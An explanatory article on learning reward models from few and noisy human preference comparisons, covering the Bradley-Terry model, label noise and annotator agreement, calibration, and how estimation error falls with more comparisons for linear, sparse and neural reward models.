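# Reward models learned from few and noisy human preference labels

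## How is a reward model learned from human comparisons?

A reward model is a function that scores items, fitted to human choices so that the items people prefer tend to score higher. The items can be chatbot answers, summaries of the same article, or ways for a robot arm to put down a cup. People only pick the better of two items, and a fitting procedure searches for scores that would have made those picks likely. Each pick is called a *comparison*, or preference label. The fitted function can then score items that no person has looked at.

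Developers of language models mostly use reward models for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. They also use them for best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses to a request and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

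Human comparisons are still expensive to collect. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and much of the early data unusable. Labels on an older model's output also lose value, because training works best on comparisons between responses from the current family of models.

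What counts as "few" depends on the field. A system that adapts to one person may learn from tens of comparisons. Robotics projects typically use hundreds to thousands, and language models tens of thousands or more. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 comparisons for one task, summarising Reddit posts, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*.

### From a choice to a probability

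Liu and colleagues reproduce a record from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. The response from Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, was "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's response was Cyril Ramaphosa, as of the model's last update, with advice to check the latest sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. Fitting a reward model uses only the prompt, the two responses and the choice. Labellers often give more detail, such as a rating on an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better", but Lambert observes that developers commonly reduce the rating to A or B before training.

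To connect choices with scores, nearly everyone uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of response A and r(B) for the reward of response B. The Bradley-Terry model then sets

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where exp(z) means e raised to the power z. The right-hand side is the logistic function of the reward gap. With equal rewards it gives exp(0) = 1 and a probability of one half. With a gap of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is 0.73. With a gap of 2, exp(−2) is about 0.14, which gives 0.88. Larger gaps bring the probability close to 1 but never to it, so the model always leaves room for a label that goes the "wrong" way.

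*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind choosing this S-shaped curve over others. It assumes that every response has a fixed true reward, and that each annotator perceives that reward plus a personal bias for or against the response and always picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution across annotators, the share of annotators who pick A is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, whose curve has much the same shape.

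*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a more complicated process. Fitting the model does not reduce human values to a single number, and some patterns of preference can't be represented by it at all. For example, if most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences.

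### Fitting the scores

The fitting procedure needs a measure of how badly a given set of scores matches the recorded choices. The standard one is the log-loss (also known as cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood). For one comparison it is

loss = −log P(the response the person chose)

with the natural logarithm, and the procedure looks for the reward function with the lowest average loss over all the comparisons.

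| Reward gap (A minus B) | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the person chose A | Loss if the person chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Confidence raises the loss on a wrong prediction far more than it lowers the loss on a right one. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each comparison changes the scores, and its size equals the probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, a label for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, while a label for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. Surprising labels therefore change the model most, which can help or harm it, since mistaken labels are often surprising.

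Suppose a response's score, or reward, is a weighted sum of two yes-or-no features, with weights invented for this example: whether it names the right president (1.5) and whether it includes a caveat (−0.5). GPT-4's answer has both features and scores 1.0. The Flan answer has neither and scores 0. The gap is 1, so the model gives GPT-4's answer a 73% chance of winning. Fitting the model means adjusting the two weights until the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

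This is logistic regression. The inputs are the differences between the two responses' features, since the gap between two weighted sums is a weighted sum of those differences, and the output is the choice. There is no intercept, because swapping the two responses must flip the sign of the gap. Liu and colleagues write the general case as r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where x is the prompt, y the response, φ the list of features and η the list of weights. If a neural network replaces the weighted sum, the loss stays the same, but the best parameters are harder to find and training may not reach the best possible fit.

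The example also shows how little we can learn from one comparison. The two answers differ by one on both features, so the label constrains only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would have given the same gap of 1 and the same loss, although they imply that people like caveats. We would need another comparison to distinguish the two sets of weights, such as one between two correct answers of which only one has a caveat.

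### What comparisons leave open

Adding 100 to the reward of every response leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss don't change either. Comparisons can therefore determine rewards only up to an additive constant, and a raw score of 3.2 has no meaning on its own.

Labellers usually compare language model responses to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the fit to the data. For example, all responses to a question about South Africa could get one constant and all responses to a request for a poem another. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. Developers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, shifted their scores after training so that the human-written reference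 summaries averaged 0.

Comparison data can show whether the gaps between rewards are too large or too small. For example, doubling all the rewards turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-reward option from 73% to 88%.

Comparisons determine the scores up to a constant only if they link the items together. For a fixed list of items, the comparison graph must be strongly connected, a condition that *ResponseRank* (2025) restates. This means that however the items are split into two groups, each group contains an item that beat an item in the other. If each item has its own score and labellers compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the comparisons don't determine how the poems' scores relate to the recipes'. If one item wins all its comparisons, raising its score always lowers the loss, so its best-fitting score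 is infinite.

### Why a table of scores is not enough

Bradley and Terry used the formula to give each item its own score, without any features. This works well for ranking chatbots. In the public arena that Sun and colleagues describe, people compared the responses of 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In theory, the number of random comparisons needed to estimate N scores grows at least as fast as N log N, so 1.7 million is easily enough for 130 scores.

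Reward modelling compares individual responses, and a typical response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons. A table with a separate score for each response, fitted to such data, would put every winner infinitely far above its loser and could not compare either one with any other response. It would also have no scores for new responses, which are the ones the reward model is needed for.

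Features solve both problems. If the reward is a function of a response's features, then a comparison between two responses also gives information about every other response that resembles them, including those not yet written. Sports analysts use features in the same way when they rate a new team from its line-up before it has played. Sun and colleagues trace the linear version of this idea to Springall in 1973.

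Reward models differ in where their features come from. Sometimes a person chooses a few by hand, such as a robot's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle, and the fit sets one weight for each. Other models take their features from a pretrained neural network, which turns a prompt and response into a long list of numbers (768 for the smallest GPT-2, 8,192 for LLaMA 70B). Developers either freeze the network and fit only a *linear head*, which has one weight per number, or train the network along with the head. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that could already write summaries, added a linear head with random weights, and trained the whole model on the comparisons. According to Liu and colleagues, reward models for language are often built this way, with training that adjusts every parameter. Some models combine the approaches, such as the small neural networks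 that Sun and colleagues fit on top of a fixed list of features.

When people compare stretches of behaviour rather than texts, the reward function usually scores each step, and the sum of these scores goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, as in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses the same loss to fit a separate reward model to each user's comparisons, rather than one model for everyone.

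### Measuring how good the fit is

All the usual measures of a reward model use comparisons held out from fitting. The simplest is pairwise accuracy, the share of these comparisons in which the item people preferred gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench* (2024), a public test set for language reward models, reports the percentage of pairs in which the better response outscores the worse one.

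Accuracy on held-out comparisons depends only on the order of the scores, while log-loss also depends on how confident the predictions are, so two reward models can have the same accuracy but different log-losses. Suppose that 73% of people choose A over B in a set of pairs. One reward model scores A higher by 1, and another scores A higher by 2. Both rank A first, so both have an accuracy of 73%. But the average log-loss is 0.58 for the first model and 0.66 for the second, which is overconfident. Its log-loss is close to the 0.69 that a model would get by predicting 50% for every pair.

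The overconfident model is badly *calibrated*. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things happen, just as it rains on 30% of the days when a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. Researchers usually check calibration by sorting predictions into bins (*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses ten) and finding the difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. It is 15 percentage points for the model that predicts 88% where people choose A 73% of the time.

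In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that asks for the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the match was imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes high benchmark accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for strong results in RLHF training.

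A reward model's error on these measures can come from bias, variance or irreducible noise. *Bias* is the error that would remain even with unlimited labels because the model class cannot express the true preferences. For example, a model whose only inputs are correctness and caveats cannot fully capture the preferences of people who like jokes. *Variance* is the error from fitting the model to one particular sample of labels, since another sample from the same people would have given a different model. *Irreducible noise* is the part of people's choices that the items do not determine. Where people split 73 to 27, even the true reward function gets 27 of every 100 comparisons wrong.

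## How noisy are human preference labels, and how much does one label tell?

Two people who compare the same pair of chatbot responses often disagree, and one person who sees the pair twice often gives different answers. Researchers call all of this label noise, but it comes from close calls, carelessness, lasting differences in taste, and questions on which people have no settled view. Collecting more labels removes only some of this noise.

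### Where the noise comes from

In *Preference Data*, Lambert reproduces two responses that ChatGPT asked him to choose between. They are so similar that a person could easily pick one today and the other tomorrow. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this random variation, and the size of a reward gap cannot be estimated without some of it. With enough labels, the share favouring each response approaches the true probability that people choose it, so the noise from close calls averages out.

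Careless errors happen when people misread a response, click the wrong button or stop paying attention. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared chatbot responses written with and without access to their personal memories. The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgments, or 16%, because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other odd behaviour. Random errors average out enough to preserve which response is preferred, but they shrink the estimated reward gap. If 88% of people prefer A and 20% of labels flip at random, A still wins 73% of the recorded labels, but a model fitted without accounting for the flips will estimate a reward gap of 1 when the true gap is 2. Errors that consistently favour one side can do more damage. Someone who always clicks the right-hand response adds random errors if the software shuffles the positions, but biases the labels towards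 one model if its responses always appear on the right.

Stable disagreement can remain even when everyone answers carefully. If 60% of people like short answers and 40% like long ones, collecting more labels gives a more precise estimate of that split but doesn't shrink it. The amount of disagreement in the data also depends on whom the researchers hire and what they ask. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries gave their own opinions instead of applying a set of rules, so the data includes more of this disagreement.

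In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had the same 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100, to find the sources of stable disagreement. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27% in a separate analysis. Groups of people therefore differ systematically, but a person's background is a weak predictor of how they will rate a particular request.

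### Answers without a settled preference

People also answer questions they have no real opinion about. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator in the PRISM dataset who rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In that exchange, the user wrote "Hello" and the model answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues think this annotator cared about the question but formed an opinion on the spot, seeing the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other.

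They sorted 44 such cases, in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 25 reflected no preference, 14 a preference made up on the spot, 4 a misunderstanding of the task and 1 a real but wavering view. The sample contains only inconsistent ratings, so it can't show how common they are. A missing preference is also hard to tell from carelessness, since an annotator who clicks through greetings without reading them would leave the same record.

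If people without a preference choose at random, their labels average out to an even split. The model then learns a reward gap of zero, which is correct, but the labels provide no other information. Labels become misleading when something irrelevant, such as the wording of a request, determines the answer. One PluriHarms rater gave a score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for nearly the same thing. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 17% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. Collecting more labels on one wording would make its average score more precise but would not remove the effect of the wording.

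Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's harm judgment on 18.6% of requests, but their appendix supports a figure of about 11%. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the majority label on 17 of 150 requests. Using only the less consistent half changed it on 11, and adding the two counts gives a share close to 18.6%. Careful raters could also count as inconsistent under their measure. It is high when a person's ratings vary a lot within one category of harm, but Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that range from benign to clearly harmful, so separating mild requests from severe ones could raise it.

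### How often people agree

Agreement rates in the early language-model datasets were roughly 60% to 80%, compared with 50% by chance. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest. Pairs of labellers agreed on the better summary 72% of the time. The researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other 73% of the time on a subset of the data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) selected crowdworkers mainly for how well they wrote and let them decide what counted as helpful. The crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time, on some 320 comparisons that Bai and colleagues suspected were harder than average.

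Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover a wider range of judgments. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a 2024 dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people choose the more persuasive of two arguments. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had panels of five experts compare the aesthetic quality of images, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three raters compare responses in conversations with people who have dementia. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used over 6,400 annotators to collect three to five labels for each pair of chatbot responses.

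| Study | Who judged what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Jha | Two experts, chatbot responses | Same label on 49.9% of pairs |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Two annotators, persuasive arguments | Same choice on 56.0% of pairs |
| *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | Five experts, images | All five agree on 42.4% of pairs, at least four on 65.6% |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Three raters, dementia care | Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 |
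| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | One person twice, responses to their own queries | Same choice on 68.0% of pairs |
| Wang and colleagues | Three annotators, chatbot responses, after filtering | Weighted kappa of 0.89 |

These figures are not directly comparable. Jha counts a tie as a third possible label, so two people picking among the labels at random would agree a third of the time, not half, and 49.9% is above chance. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons where either person was indifferent. Kappa corrects for chance, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues measured the 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference after keeping the three labels that agreed best on each pair and dropping the pairs where even those were far apart, so agreement between two new annotators would be lower.

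Differences in taste between people can't explain why people who repeated their own choices after three days matched them only 68% of the time. The researchers had also picked pairs with substantial differences. But the figure rests on 75 comparisons by ten people, so the true rate could plausibly be from the high fifties to the high seventies. In some of the mismatches, people may have switched to "about the same" rather than reversed their choice.

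Ideally, a dataset would have repeat labels from the same person and labels from different people on the same pairs. If people agree with themselves much more than with each other, most of the noise is stable disagreement between people. Few datasets allow this comparison. Jha found that PRISM never has two people label the same item and that HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset in the HelpSteer series, doesn't record who gave which label.

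### Agreement rises as responses differ more

In Stiennon and colleagues' data, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least skilled labellers on the hardest pairs, which were two summaries from the same model, to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. Agreement among the researchers, which shows the effect of difficulty more clearly, rose from 65% on the hardest pairs to 80% on the easiest, and to 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have led some researchers to give way, but it probably also exposed details that one of them had missed. If so, much of their disagreement was not a lasting difference in taste.

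Other datasets also suggest that labels are noisier when the two responses are close in quality. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of choices they had first marked as "much better" and 58.6% of those marked "slightly better", but these figures come from only 46 and 29 comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance. Bai and colleagues, who had far more data, grouped held-out comparisons by the score gap that their reward model predicted and checked how often crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring response. For helpfulness, the share rose with the gap and almost exactly followed the logistic curve that the Bradley-Terry model predicts if most of the noise comes from chance variation between close responses.

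Jha's results seem to conflict with this, because the expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% of pairs when the two language models were close in overall quality and on 51% when they were far apart. But the gap in overall quality between two models doesn't reliably predict the gap between their answers to a given question. Strong and weak models often answer an easy question equally well, so choosing between their answers is still hard.

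### The ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement limits the accuracy that any reward model can reach. Suppose that each judge gives the majority's answer with probability p, independently of the others. Two judges agree if both give that answer or neither does, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If each judge independently picks the majority's answer with probability p = 0.85, two judges agree on 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 74.5% of pairs. A perfect model, which always predicts the majority's answer, matches a single judge's label 85% of the time. A reward model that matches 80% of these labels must pick the majority's answer on about 93% of pairs, since 0.93 × 0.85 + 0.07 × 0.15 is about 0.80. The average judge picks that answer on only 85% of pairs.

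To find the ceiling from a measured agreement rate a, solve for p:

p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If all pairs are equally hard, the 72% agreement between Stiennon and colleagues' labellers gives a ceiling of 83% on how often a perfect model can match a label. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 44% of the pairs and chooses at random on the other 56%. Two labellers still agree on 44% + 28% = 72% of pairs, but a perfect model also matches only 72% of labels. In general, the ceiling lies between the agreement rate and the value for equally hard pairs.

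Combining several labels on each test pair raises the ceiling on measured accuracy, as long as most people would agree on which response is better. If each judge is right 85% of the time (p = 0.85), the majority of three is right 94% of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, using the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The formula would give 78% if all the pairs were equally hard, and there would be no gain if the disagreement came only from pairs on which everyone guesses. The data are too limited to be conclusive, but they suggest that most of the noise in those labels averages out.

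The calculation also helps in comparing models with people. When a model is scored on how often it matches the majority's choice, the fair human benchmark is how often one person matches it. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the majority on 72% of pairs, compared with 65% for one person. Two people agreed with each other on only 56% of pairs, so using that figure as the benchmark would exaggerate the model's lead.

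Jha's main finding is that experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. Chance could account for much of that figure, and possibly all of it, without any stable disagreement between the two groups. If all four judges came from a single group with p = 0.85, and ties were impossible, two unanimous pairs of judges would still contradict each other about 6% of the time. With p = 0.80, they would do so about 11% of the time. Averaged over the whole dataset, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six language models in the same order, although Jha calculates that a ranking of 20 models would almost certainly have differed between the two groups.

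### What flipped labels cost

We can learn a lot from one label if we only want to know which of two responses the majority prefers. A label from a judge with p = 0.85 raises the probability that the majority prefers the chosen response from 50% to 85%. A second label that agrees raises it to 97%, and one that disagrees brings it back to 50%.

A reward model also has to learn how large the gap is, which takes more labels. Let Δ be the reward gap and p now the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers A. If each label has a chance e of being flipped (the flip rate), the probability that the recorded label favours A is

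q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Fisher information measures how much information one label gives about Δ. It is the squared slope of q with respect to Δ, divided by the variance of the label, q(1 − q). After n labels on the same gap, the standard error of the best estimate is about 1/√(n × information).

The slope of p is p(1 − p), so the slope of q is (1 − 2e)p(1 − p). Without flips the information is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the two responses are tied. With flips, the share of the information that remains is

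(1 − 2e)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

In a near-tie, p and q are both close to one half, so the fraction is close to 1 and a label keeps about (1 − 2e)² of its information. A flip rate of 20% leaves 0.6² = 36%, so we need 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as many labels for the same precision. With 100 clean labels on a near-tie, the standard error of the measured gap is 0.20. With 20% flips it rises to 0.33, and we need about 278 labels to bring it back to 0.20.

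| Reward gap | Information in a clean label | Left after 10% flips | Left after 20% flips | Labels needed with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 64% | 36% | 2.8 times as many |
| 1 | 0.20 | 58% | 31% | 3.3 times |
| 2 | 0.10 | 43% | 19% | 5.2 times |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24% | 9% | 11 times |

Flips remove more information about the gap when it is large, because we estimate its size from upsets, the rare cases where someone prefers the weaker response. At a gap of 3, only 5% of clean labels are upsets. With 20% flips, 23% of the recorded labels look like upsets, and about five in six of those are errors. The order of the two responses is much easier to recover, since 77% of the labels still favor the better one. Training methods that account for flips can correct the estimated gap, but they can't restore the lost information.

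These calculations assume that flips are random, equally common on all pairs and of a known rate. The rate is hard to measure because an agreement rate of 72% could come from careless labellers or from careful ones judging close pairs. Disagreement on easy pairs gives a rough upper limit on the flip rate. The best of Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with the researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons. If flips caused all the remaining disagreement, and labellers and researchers made them equally often, the flip rate would be about 8%, and a label on a near-tie would keep 70% of its information. A flip rate of 20% is therefore probably too pessimistic for trained and supervised labellers, though it may not be for crowdworkers who get little training or feedback.

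## How fast does the error fall as comparisons are added?

If a reward model has a fixed number of weights and can express people's true preferences, its squared error is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of comparisons. Halving the typical error of a score therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. The error is much smaller if only a few of the weights matter. For deep networks, the known guarantees are far weaker.

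### A separate score for each item

The simplest case is a fixed list of n items, each with its own score, and N comparisons between them. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derive the *minimax* error for this case, the smallest error that any method can guarantee whatever the true scores are. They assume that the outcomes are independent, that researchers choose the pairs in advance, and that choices follow a known curve such as the Bradley-Terry one. When labellers compare all pairs equally often, the squared error summed over the items is n²/N, or n/N per item, up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on n or N. Minimising the log-loss achieves this rate. Each item appears in 2N/n comparisons on average, and we would expect the same n/N rate from averaging that many noisy observations.

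The result also requires a limit on how large the scores can be. Without one, the worst-case error is infinite, because a lead of 5 points produces almost the same labels as a lead of 50.

The error also depends on which pairs labellers compare. If 100 items are nearly tied and labellers make 10,000 comparisons in a chain, they compare each item only with its neighbours, about 101 times per link. Each comparison of near-tied items carries 0.25 units of information, so the standard error of the gap between neighbours is about 0.20. The gap between the two ends of the chain is the sum of 99 such gaps, so its standard error is 2.0. If labellers instead spread the 10,000 comparisons over all 4,950 pairs, each pair gets only about two, but the other 98 items also link every pair indirectly, so the standard error of any gap is 0.20. The last column of the table also covers two other patterns.

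| Which pairs labellers compare | Summed squared error, from Shah and colleagues | Standard error of the worst-measured gap (100 items, 10,000 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | n²/N | 0.20 |
| Every item with one reference item | n²/N | 0.28 |
| All pairs within two groups of 50, plus one pair across | Between n³/N and n⁴/N | About 1.0 |
| Neighbours in a chain | Between n³/N and n⁴/N | 2.0 |

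The chain design estimates the gap between neighbours as precisely as the all-pairs design estimates any gap. Shah and colleagues prove more generally that the squared error of the predicted gaps, averaged over the pairs that labellers compared, is of order n/N whichever pairs those are. A model would therefore do well on held-out comparisons between neighbours even if it ranked distant items badly.

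Asking people for numerical ratings, or to pick the best of a handful of items, instead of pairwise comparisons changes the constant but not how the error depends on n and N.

### Linear rewards

A table of scores is a linear reward in which each item has its own feature. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) extends the result to any fixed list of d features. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the average squared error of the fitted reward gaps over the compared pairs is of order d/N.

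The average error can be small even when the weights are wrong. If every comparison were like the earlier one between GPT-4's answer and Flan's, the predicted gaps would soon be accurate, but the labels would still constrain only the sum of the two weights.

When N is much larger than d, the fitted model's log-loss on new comparisons from the same source exceeds that of the true reward function by about d/(2N), according to standard large-sample theory. With 768 features, the excess is about 0.04 after 10,000 comparisons and 0.004 after 100,000. The approximation fails when N is close to d or below it. With fewer comparisons than features, some set of weights can usually reproduce every label, including the mistakes.

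The constant in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's bound gets worse as rewards get larger. Let M be the largest reward that the limits on features and weights allow. The bound on the squared error contains the factor 1/γ², where

γ = 1 / (2 + exp(M) + exp(−M))

This γ equals p(1 − p) at a reward gap of M, which is the information in one clean label at that gap. The factor is about 26 for M = 1, 490 for M = 3 and 22,600 for M = 5. The bound treats every comparison as if it had the largest reward gap the limits allow, so it is too pessimistic for data with many small gaps.

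### An accurate fit can still pick bad responses

A *policy* is a rule for choosing responses, and the greedy policy always chooses the one with the highest fitted score. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 reward on average, no matter how many comparisons the scores are fitted to.

A smaller invented example shows how this can happen. The true rewards of three responses are 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. Labellers compare A with B thousands of times, but C with B only once. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it does, the fit raises C's score as far as the limit on scores allows, which can put it above A. The greedy policy then picks C, whose true reward is 1.5 lower than A's. More comparisons of A with B don't correct this, but the average error over the compared pairs still falls towards zero, because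 only one comparison includes C.

Comparing C more often is the obvious remedy when there are only three responses, but a language model can write so many different responses that some will always be unlike anything in the data.

To address this, Zhu and colleagues propose a pessimistic method. It fits the weights as usual, then finds all the weights statistically compatible with the data. It rates each policy by the lowest average reward that any of those weights give it, and picks the policy with the highest rating. In the example, a single win leaves C's score very uncertain, so its lowest plausible value is poor and the method picks A. The chosen policy loses reward of order √(d/N), multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the data cover the best responses. The data don't have to cover the bad ones. For problems where that factor has a known limit, no method can improve on this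 by more than a constant factor.

Developers can't compute this directly for a neural network. Instead, they commonly penalise the language model for moving far from its starting point, which keeps it near responses that the labels cover. Zhu and colleagues see their theorem as a justification for that penalty. Their four-response case is constructed, so it proves the failure is possible but can't show how common it is.

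### When only a few features matter

Someone choosing a phone may care about the price, the camera and the interface and ignore everything else on the specification sheet. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that only k of the d weights differ from zero, without assuming that anyone knows which. The minimax squared error is then of order

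k log(d/k) / N

in place of d/N. For d = 4,096 and k = 40, k log(d/k) is about 185. Ignoring constants, the sparse model needs 4,096/185, or about 22 times fewer comparisons for the same error.

The logarithm comes from having to find the relevant features. Picking 40 features out of 4,096 takes about 320 bits of information, and a comparison provides at most one bit. Several hundred comparisons could in principle identify them, but noisy labels provide much less than one bit each.

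The method that reaches this rate would have to try every set of 40 features, and there are more than 10⁹⁶ of them. The practical alternative adds a penalty to the log-loss proportional to the sum of the absolute weights (an ℓ1 penalty, as in the lasso). This sets many weights to exactly zero, and ordinary optimisation software can fit it. Its error is of order k log(d)/N, which reduces the saving in the example from a factor of 22 to a factor of 12. This rate requires that the relevant features not be close to combinations of the others. Without this condition, Yao and colleagues can prove only a rate of √(k log(d)/N), at which halving the squared error takes four times as many comparisons rather than twice as many.

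They tested the penalty on two sets of human preferences, rm-static (from Bai and colleagues' assistant data) and SHP. With frozen features from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with d = 2,048, the penalty raised test accuracy by at least 3%. When they trained the whole network on rm-static and penalised only the last layer, the gain was 0.9%. That figure is the peak of a curve fitted through the results for different penalty strengths, so it probably overstates the gain a little.

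These results support the penalty more than the assumption behind it. The baseline had no penalty, and some of the frozen-feature runs had only 800 comparisons for 2,048 weights, so almost any constraint on the weights might have helped. The number of weights that the fit kept on rm-static also rose with the data, from about 92 at 800 comparisons to 154 at 3,200. If human preferences depended on a small fixed set of these features, we would expect that number to level off eventually. There is also no particular reason to expect people's preferences to depend on individual numbers inside a language model, as they might on price or camera quality.

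### Deep networks

A linear model of frozen features can't represent a reward that depends on them in a more complicated way. A neural network can, but it has to learn the shape of the reward function as well as its weights. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the squared error of a suitably sized network is at most of order

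N^(−β/(d + 2β))

ignoring logarithms. Here d is the number of inputs and β measures the smoothness of the true reward function (roughly, how many times we can differentiate it).

With β = 2 and d = 10, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the guaranteed bound on the squared error takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many comparisons. With d = 768, the number of features in the smallest GPT-2, it takes about 10¹¹⁶ times as many. The number grows so quickly because learning an arbitrary smooth function requires examples near every point where we want a prediction. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 2^d times as many examples, or 1,024 times as many for d = 10.

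Sun and colleagues prove a somewhat better rate for small networks on top of fixed features, measuring the error in the predicted choice probabilities. For the same β and d, halving that error takes between 11 and 64 times as many comparisons, depending on a further assumption about the true probabilities. Both results are upper limits on the error, so real networks may learn much faster. Both also assume that training finds a fit close to the best possible.

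Luo and colleagues split the error into two parts that correspond to bias and variance. A larger network can approximate more reward functions, which reduces the bias, but it can also fit more of the noise. They tested this on simulated data with ten inputs and 16,384 training comparisons, using networks with between 64 and about 20 million parameters. The reward lost through bad choices first fell and then rose as the networks grew, but a wide range of sizes did almost equally well, so the exact size isn't critical for problems like this one.

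Luo and colleagues also show that clear preferences make a given error less costly. Their margin condition limits how often the best response to a prompt has a close rival. The share of prompts on which it beats a given rival with a probability of at most 1/2 + t must be no more than a constant times t^(α/(1−α)), where α lies between 0 and 1. A higher α means fewer close contests. The reward lost by the greedy policy is then at most of order

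(squared error)^(1/(3 − 2α))

Suppose the squared error is 0.001. Ignoring constants, the loss is at most 0.1 without the margin condition, 0.03 with α = 0.5, and close to 0.001 as α approaches 1. A small error in the scores changes the choice only when two responses are nearly tied, so it does little harm if near-ties are rare.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation that near-ties carry the most information about a reward gap. The margin condition doesn't change the bound on the score error and only reduces the number of wrong choices that the error causes. Clear preferences therefore help us pick the best response, even though near-ties are more useful for measuring how much better it is.

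Luo and colleagues' experiment on clear preferences doesn't separate these effects. They replaced the true win probabilities in 10% to 80% of the training comparisons with random values between 0.4 and 0.6, and the loss rose with the share replaced. Since the new probabilities were unrelated to the rewards, the experiment mainly shows the harm from noisy labels, rather than from responses that really are close in quality.

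### Transitive preferences without scores

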